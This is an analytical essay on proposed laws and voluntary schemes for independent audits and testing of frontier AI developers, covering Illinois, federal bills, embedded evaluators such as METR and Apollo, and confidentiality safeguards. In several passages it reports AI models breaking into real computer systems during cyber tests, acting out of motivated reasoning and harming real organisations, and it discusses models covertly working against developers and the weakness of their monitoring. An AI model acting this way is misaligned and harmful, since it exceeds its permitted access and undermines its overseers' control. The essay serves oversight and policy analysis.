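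Because the bill counts spending and has a low revenue threshold, it would cover some companies that Illinois does not. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on its models but earned only $60 million would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A laboratory that sold nothing would need neither, no matter how dangerous the models it used internally. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less compute, only Congress could extend the audit requirement to that developer.

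#### The yearly compliance audit

Developers in both tiers would need a yearly compliance audit. They would have to hire their first auditor within a year of enactment or within 90 days of reaching the large tier, whichever is later. Much of the wording matches the Illinois act, but the federal audit is a little narrower. The federal auditor would check only whether the developer followed its own framework, while the Illinois auditor also has to check that the framework covers the required subjects.

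The federal framework itself could be much more demanding, though. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. If those rules required realistic laboratory tests, Halden would have to promise to run them, and the auditor could check that it had.

Those rules would also determine whether large developers had to commission outside tests. The bill requires frameworks to describe how the developer uses a third party to assess the risk that a model will cross its danger thresholds. The Under Secretary could use the rules to require outside testing of every major model, or could accept the kind of vague sentence that would probably meet Illinois's requirement.

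#### Adequacy assessments by licensed bodies

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence to assess developers. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, both for models on sale and those used only inside the company. It would choose how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, for instance after a critical safety incident. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days.

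The bill does not expressly require the IVO to test a model. An IVO could instead judge the safeguards from the developer's own test results. But several clauses encourage testing. The IVO would have a right of access to systems as well as records. To get a licence, it would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer hadn't fixed it. Relying on the developer's results would therefore put its business at considerable risk.

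The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. An IVO would therefore have to estimate the benefits too. Suppose a model seems likely to speed up drug discovery but also has a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. Biosecurity experts could help assess the epidemic risk, but they have no special ability to forecast the value of new drugs, and the developer can be expected to offer an impressive forecast. On a literal reading, a sufficiently useful model could pass with fairly weak safeguards. A standard based on whether the developer had taken the precautions reasonably available to it would be easier to apply, and it wouldn't let expected profits or cures make up for weak security.

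These assessments would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first IVO able to take a client is licensed. A developer could therefore lawfully wait about eighteen months after enactment, or longer if licensing ran late, and the first report could take another six months. If no suitable IVO were ever licensed, the duty would never begin. The EU code at least requires a provider to look for an evaluator and explain why if it doesn't find one.

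#### What a bad assessment would lead to

The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold or delay unfavorable findings. Within 14 days, the developer would have to describe what it had done or would do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was adequate. The Under Secretary would receive the full exchange within 30 days of the original report.

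But the IVO could not block a release. The bill requires the developer to respond to the recommendations but does not clearly require it to carry them out. The Under Secretary would define by regulation when corrective action becomes compulsory. Each violation of the audit and assessment rules could cost up to $1 million, and every further day would count as a new violation. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost $365 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois.

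The bill would create emergency orders for the worst cases, such as a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen and whose safeguards don't work. An IVO that finds such a risk and considers it imminent would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, without warning the developer first if there was no time. This provisional order would last at most 45 days. The Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order, renewable for as long as new findings supported it.

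Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. Orders would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade an order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

The bill loosely defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could use this power against any such risk that existed today, even if the disaster itself were years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

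The same part of the bill would bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That would make it harder for a future president to impose a release gate by executive order.

#### Pre-emption and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would also pre-empt state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The Illinois audit requirement clearly falls under third-party auditing. A state might argue from the word "new" that its older laws survive, but the ban covers enforcement as well as adoption, which suggests they would not. States would keep their general laws and child-protection rules, and their attorneys general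 could opt in to receive federal reports and bring cases.

The bill could leave a gap in required audits because pre-emption would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to arrange their first federal audit. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, the Illinois audits due from January 2028 would probably never begin, and large developers wouldn't need a federal auditor until the middle of 2028. Congress could avoid this by letting state audit rules stand until the federal audits started. Illinois already allows a developer to meet its requirements by complying with a federal regime that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent, including independent audits.

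The FRONTIER Act's restriction on state laws has no end date, while the one in an earlier discussion draft would have lasted three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released shortly after Illinois lawmakers passed their bill. The draft already included IVOs. Supporters of strong external testing have to weigh the better federal assessment against a permanent loss of state power to try something stricter.

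CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September 2026 that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had expressed support for the bill's independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third parties to assess developers' work. The headline could suggest that OpenAI backs the whole bill, but the company supports only parts of it.

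Congress has made little visible progress. In early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills cleared by committee had reached the House floor.

### New York and California

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would add an audit requirement to the state's existing frontier AI law. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 15 May 2026, and its companion in the Assembly is A11636. Each large developer would have to hire a verifier every year to check whether the developer had followed its own framework. From 2029, the verifier would need accreditation from the state office that oversees frontier developers.

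The New York verifier's task would be wider than the Illinois auditor's in two respects. Verifiers would compare the developer's statements to the public and to officials with their own findings. They would also identify where the framework needs more detail before anyone can check compliance properly, which partly addresses promises as vague as "test appropriately". The developer wouldn't have to fix the vague passages, but it would have to link to a public summary that might point them out. The bill doesn't require the verifier to test a model.

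Two California bills from 2025 address external assessment without requiring it. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would let private bodies designated by the state certify developers that ask for it, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. The register could make later audit laws work better, but the bill would leave other laws to decide who needs an audit.

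### Release gates in the Senate

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill is the clearest attempt to make government testing compulsory. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which already handles nuclear secrets, and require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. The department could run classified tests, attack the model's safeguards and demand materials such as its code, training data and weights.

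The bill would bar a developer from deploying a model until it had complied with the programme, and deploying anyway would bring a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The developer would have to take part in the testing, but its model wouldn't have to pass. If the department found that a model was good at designing pathogens, it would report the finding, but the bill wouldn't automatically block the release. The department would also have to draw up a plan for a permanent system, which might include licensing, and Congress would decide whether to adopt it.

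The Hawley-Blumenthal bill guarantees more examination of the model than the FRONTIER Act does, but less of the company. Government testers could discover a dangerous ability that the developer's staff had missed, but they might learn little about whether managers ignored warnings or whether the company used a riskier model internally. The two approaches would fit together quite well, with the department sending its results to the IVO that judges the developer's precautions.

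Cooley reports that Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. The law classifies AI systems by risk, so it isn't a direct precedent for testing a general-purpose model before anyone knows how customers will use it.

Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law on 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual sexual images. In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft bill with more political weight than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised Reuters reporting on the draft, whose text had not been published.

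*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes a draft bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Developers would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

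A power to block releases is stronger than a duty to take part in tests, but officials need evidence about a model before its release to use that power well. The negotiators hadn't agreed on who would provide that evidence. Stan describes the dispute as one over who runs the safety tests, and quotes no required method or schedule. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Without that requirement, the government might have to rely on the developer's own results when deciding whether to block a model.

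The talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a separate set of principles. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes them as a framework for Congress that includes a federal role in testing, but not yet a bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have to reintroduce them.

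## The argument for making testing compulsory

Outsiders already examine frontier models under voluntary agreements. To justify a law, its supporters therefore have to show more than that outside testing is useful. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than anybody outside, and they can gain by understating the risks.
2. Outsiders find problems that developers miss or play down.
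3. Voluntary access is too narrow, or too easy for a developer to withdraw.
4. A legal duty would produce better information than goodwill does.

If all four premises hold, governments that want to know how dangerous these models are should make testing compulsory. Someone could accept the first three and still reject the conclusion, because a badly written law might produce worse information than the voluntary system it replaced.

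### What developers know and what they gain

Few dispute that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. The public may not know that a model exists until long after the developer's staff have started using it.

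It is harder to establish whether developers use this advantage to understate risk, since outsiders seldom see both the private and public versions of a claim. In 2026, METR saw both versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had given its research a large boost but had not doubled its speed. The company was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

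The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But it left out the less reassuring part of an uncertain estimate, and that omission could matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

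A clearer case is the set of incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company wrote to Congress that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test environment, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later revised this account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lawmakers who had only the letter would have worried about the test environment and overlooked the faults in the models.

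There is also good evidence on the other side. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the report's most serious disclosure. A company determined to look safe would have left the lapse out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to other awkward disclosures, including AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

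Developers can also gain from exaggerating risks, since a model too dangerous to release sounds very capable. The premise is too strong if it means that companies always play risks down. But the argument still holds if companies sometimes have reasons to play risks down and outsiders usually can't tell when. The filter gap also supports this weaker claim, because the public learned of the gap only when Anthropic chose to publish it.

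### What outsiders have found

In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions. METR published its view of that estimate on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal version of the report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

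METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but it based this mostly on the limits of what the models could do rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that readers of the public version could not have reached.

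METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the fact that it agreed. A company that is safe because its monitoring works may stay safe when it trains a better model, but one that is safe because its models can't yet cause a catastrophe loses some of that protection with every new model. People who read only "low risk" can't tell which kind of safety they are relying on.

An earlier review followed much the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) examined a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed with the conclusion because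 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

METR accepted the company's conclusion in all these reviews. So far its work has exposed weak arguments for conclusions that were probably true, and there is no sign that it stopped a release. This work is still useful, but it doesn't show that outsiders catch disasters that developers would have let through.

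Outsiders can also help by making a company look harder at its own records. Before disclosing the July incidents, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth break-in itself, but it might have missed it for much longer if it hadn't been preparing transcripts for an outside organization.

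Government testers have found specific flaws that developers then fixed. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked their safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI closed the holes within one business day. CAISI had seen the product's design early but ran this test after release, so some users had already been exposed.

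In 2026 the UK institute found a problem that was much harder to fix. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, after turning off the usual cyber safeguards and deliberately leaving internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

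The same episodes show that outside testing also creates risks. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in environments built by an outside evaluation partner, which had connected them to the open internet by mistake. A law that led to more tests of models without their safeguards, but set no containment rules, could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

### How much voluntary access gives

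CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and so is the scheme that President Trump's June 2026 executive order created. The companies that signed the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge sets no obvious minimum for what the evaluators must see, so a fairly superficial investigation could satisfy it.

Testing just before release also comes too late to catch some problems, even when the company cooperates. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that a misaligned model could do its worst damage inside the company, for example by corrupting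 the training of its successor. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside the developer with the same access as employees. It would get more work if companies agreed, but that doesn't affect its point about timing.

Amodei committed Anthropic to this kind of access in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. By mid-October six METR staff had company equipment, desks and access to Anthropic's internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

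OpenAI named four outside assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The terms differ from one assessor to another:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits on publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions | Open-ended |
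| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Four months |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | Six weeks |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Redactions | A first phase, with a further assessment planned |
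| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings | Continuing |

The OpenAI arrangements are much narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it, even though internal models are a large part of the reason for embedding assessors. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no public official is listed as a recipient.

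NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the original pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but suspects OpenAI is retreating to the weaker promise in the White House accord. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. In the industry's own terms, that role is closer to supplementation than to a check on the company.

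The assessors did negotiate a valuable right to tell readers when OpenAI refuses a request or removes evidence, and to explain how this affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI also can't ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Even so, it would often be hard for a reader to tell whether the removed material was a trade secret or merely embarrassing to OpenAI.

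METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a developer can withhold when it has the right to redact. Between August and October, METR interviewed researchers and saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

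McCandlish's reason may well be sincere, and it points to a problem that more access won't solve. The more access an evaluator has to a company, the more of the evidence is likely to be commercially valuable. A lightweight review of a written report came out with no redactions, while the assessment with much better access came out without its best evidence.

Developers can also end these arrangements. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges understates how much revoking it would hurt Anthropic. If Anthropic threw METR out after a critical report, the news would probably do more damage than the report. A company could more easily let an agreement expire, refuse a few requests or gradually narrow the scope. Most of OpenAI's pilots will end without anyone having to cancel them. Transluce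 and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details.

#### Kept and broken promises

Developers have a mixed record of keeping their pledges on testing. Anthropic largely kept Amodei's promise within about a month. Another point in the companies' favour is that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside them, in a pilot in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks.

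Altman has not yet fulfilled his promise of employee-level access, though OpenAI could still do so in a later phase. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report and did not publish one until weeks later. Google said it had kept its commitments.

Developers have also rewritten commitments that became inconvenient. Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped its unilateral promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be a good reason, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can revise when circumstances change.

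Many of the early pledges were also too vague to break. The companies that promised the White House outside testing in 2023 could meet that pledge by hiring a few contractors for a week. This makes it impossible to give a sensible percentage of pledges kept. The premise that voluntary access is too narrow holds for most arrangements at the end of 2026, but only partly for METR's at Anthropic. The worry that companies could withdraw access is reasonable, but it is based more on the terms of the agreements than on any case of a company expelling its evaluators.

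### Would a legal duty do better?

Illinois won't require its first AI audits until 2028, so the best evidence on compulsory audits comes from another part of the technology industry. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor judges whether the platform has met each of its duties under the act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them. It must also publish the audit report.

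The first audit reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accountancy firms. They found platforms in breach of particular duties, so auditors will sometimes report failings by the company that pays them. The duty to be audited also covers every platform above the threshold, including those that would never have hired an auditor voluntarily, and it applies every year, whatever the last report found. No voluntary scheme for frontier AI has either feature.

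Critics mostly object to how the audits handle the act's vaguer duties. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks such as harm to elections or to children. The act doesn't specify what counts as effective, so auditors have relied on the platforms' own interpretations and tended to check whether a process existed, not whether it reduced harm. Halden would do well under this kind of audit, in which a platform could earn a good mark for holding regular meetings about election interference even if they achieved nothing.

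The audits did not lead to the first fine under the act either. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over its misleading blue ticks, its poor archive of advertisements and the obstacles it put in researchers' way. The Commission had set out its preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out. Those findings came from its own investigators, who had legal powers and some knowledge of how platforms work.

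The European experience supports a fairly modest version of the fourth premise. A legal duty reliably produces information from every large company every year, but the quality of that information depends on what the law requires auditors to examine. Officials might therefore learn less about a model's dangers from the Illinois audit than METR already knows about those of Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments could be considerably more informative, and a federal official would see them in full, whereas the government will see only the published version of Transluce's findings.

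Opponents of a mandate have a strong argument that voluntary access is already extensive, is improving quickly, and could get worse if testing became compulsory. In 2025, outside evaluators of a new Claude model had about a week. By October 2026, six of them had desks at Anthropic. Brinsa reports that METR got better access than it expected for its study of research speed, and that the evidence included informal Slack polls in which staff estimated how much AI was helping them. Hardly any lawyer would let a company volunteer such material to an auditor whose findings could lead to a penalty of $1 million a day. Staff would choose their words more carefully, and managers might hand over only what the statute listed.

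A statute can also require a testing method that soon becomes outdated. If Congress had made external testing compulsory in 2025, it might well have required tests of the finished model shortly before release, because that was the usual practice. Developers could then have spent their time and money on those tests while the more serious risks moved to training and internal use. Companies and evaluators who are free to experiment can change their methods within weeks.

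This reply is convincing against a law that replaces what METR does now with a compliance checklist, but weaker against one that sets a minimum and leaves companies free to offer more. Even that law would discourage some voluntary sharing, since an auditor or prosecutor might later use what a company had shared against it. Legislators could reduce this problem by barring the use of voluntarily shared material in penalty cases, except where it reveals a serious danger or a deliberate lie.

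The reply also assumes that access will keep improving without pressure, but the timing of the companies' promises gives some reason to doubt that. Amodei and Altman made them in September 2026. In the previous three months, models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems, Illinois had enacted its audit law and Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act. The companies may have acted mainly out of concern about the incidents. But if the prospect of legislation also influenced them, defeating the legislation would remove some of their motive to provide the voluntary access that opponents propose as the alternative.

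## The confidentiality objection

Any serious test of a frontier model shows outsiders something that the developer keeps private, and a legal duty would take away the developer's right to refuse. Opponents of a mandate can point to four dangers, which people often group together as "confidentiality". A rival might learn how the developer trains its models. A thief might get the weights through a tester with poor security. A test might produce details that help someone build a weapon. A frank report might become evidence in court. Each danger needs a different remedy, since a ban on photocopying, for example, protects a trade secret but does not keep a report out of court.

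### Trade secrets

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, says outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly if doing so would reveal sensitive intellectual property or require infrastructure that the developer can't share securely.

Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to have more access, but they accept that secrets could leak. A tester with grey-box access may see the score that a model gives to every possible next word. The model calculates those many thousands of scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so someone who collects enough scores can work out the list's length, which is a clue to the model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

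Confidentiality would be a reason to reject a mandate only if testers needed secrets that no arrangement could protect, and if the commercial harm outweighed the value of the tests. Most of what the current laws and bills require is far from meeting those conditions. An auditor checking whether Halden's board approved a release needs minutes and test records, not details of how the model was trained. The objection is much stronger in a case like METR's October study of research speed at Anthropic, where the evidence was nearly identical to the information that had to be kept secret.

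Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people hired to break into computer systems). These examples show that contracts and controlled access can work, but they somewhat understate the risk of sharing information with AI evaluators. An evaluator who learns a useful training technique may be able to explain it to a rival in a sentence, whereas an accountant who learns a company's profit margins can't do much to help a rival build the product. Rules about where evaluators can work next may therefore matter more than rules about documents.

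### Theft of the weights

Developers rarely give evaluators a copy of a frontier model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a paper written largely by Google staff, attributes this to the size of the investment in the model and the model's dangerous abilities. A copy on a tester's server would be only as safe as that server, and many testers are small organisations that could not match a large developer's security.

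The confidentiality objection would be a very good argument against a law that made developers send their weights to every auditor. Illinois's act and the FRONTIER Act don't do this, and both let the developer keep an auditor's review on its own premises. The objection applies more to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the Department of Energy could demand the weights.

Some risk remains even if the weights stay where they are. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester with white-box access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or, in extreme cases, the weights. A malicious tester, or anyone who stole a tester's password, could also ask a helpful-only version of the model for help with a cyberattack. But developers already run these risks with their own employees. The objection would justify rejecting a mandate only if a few screened testers on company equipment greatly increased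 these risks, which seems unlikely.

### Dangerous findings

A tester who proves that a model can help someone make a pathogen may have to write down part of the method. Charnock and colleagues note that full test transcripts could reveal details about particular pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. They suggest restricting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security.

The risk that testing will spread dangerous knowledge is a good reason to limit who reads a test report, but not to skip the test. The model can produce the same material for anyone who gets past its filters, and the developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The risk would be a good reason to reject a mandate only if testing spread dangerous knowledge faster than it helped developers contain it.

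Open-weight models are a harder case. If testers find a way around a closed model's safeguards, they can keep the details secret until the developer fixes the problem. With an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, they might have to do so indefinitely.

### Legal exposure

Cooley, which advises technology companies, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege before their first audits.

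In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential legal advice from an opponent. It protects what the client and lawyer told each other, but not the underlying facts, and a client who shows the advice to an outsider usually loses the protection. It would be hard to extend this privilege to a legally required audit that an outsider carries out and the company must publish in part. Halden could first ask its lawyers to run a private rehearsal, some of which might be privileged, but the auditor might then ask to see it. Neither the audit section of the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act addresses whether Halden could refuse.

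The "roadmap" complaint is a weak objection to a mandate, because much of an audit's purpose is to show regulators where the unresolved risks are. Private lawsuits are a more serious problem, because they would give staff another reason to choose their words carefully. If an engineer told an auditor that Halden's biology filter missed one dangerous question in twenty, a plaintiff might quote the remark years later.

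Legal exposure would defeat the case for a mandate only if this caution meant that officials learned less with compulsory audits than without them, and if legislators couldn't prevent that. But legislators can reduce the caution. American law already bars parties in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. Congress could protect audit reports in the same way and leave plaintiffs free to prove the facts by other means. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, but it wouldn't keep their reports out of lawsuits against developers.

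### Review on the developer's premises

Other industries have already developed most of the precautions for protecting secrets during an inspection, and a frontier developer could combine them. Halden would first screen the auditor's staff and have them sign confidentiality agreements. It would give each of them a temporary account that opens only the files needed for their task and expires automatically on an agreed date. They would read the most sensitive documents in a room at Halden's offices, with an escort, and could not connect their own devices to its wireless network. Halden would log which files they opened and what they did with them.

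Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain secrets to only part of the audit team. They also propose using AI systems to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. That could work if the auditor controls the AI, but if Halden's own model wrote the summary, the auditor would be relying on the product it was examining.

Testing on the developer's machines follows the same principle. The weights stay on Halden's servers, and the tester uses an interface that passes questions to the model and returns its answers, along with some of its internal activity if the test requires it.

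These precautions have drawbacks. An auditor who can't take notes away may struggle to show later why they reached a conclusion. If Halden can see every question a tester asks, it may include those questions, deliberately or by accident, in the training data for its next model. The model could then do well on the test without being any safer.

### Testing without seeing the weights

Trask and colleagues tried to solve this last problem by hiding the test from the developer as well as the weights from the tester. They used a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The method works roughly as follows:

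1. One party starts the enclave on a rented cloud machine.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside. Both parties check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the tester uploads the questions, through encrypted connections.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out parts of its own, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
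5. When both approve, the enclave runs the test, gives the results to whoever the parties chose, and shuts down.

An earlier trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used five questions and GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, so there was little to protect. The new trial used a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and private questions, which no model had processed before, about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private questions.

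AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Removing all of Google's proprietary functions from the model's software would have taken too much engineering work, so outsiders could not inspect all the code. Google's services also signed and verified the report containing the fingerprint. The method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against the user, but in this trial the cloud provider was also the company AVERI was hiding its questions from. Running one company's model on another's cloud would be a better demonstration for testers, although the developer might then worry more about its weights.

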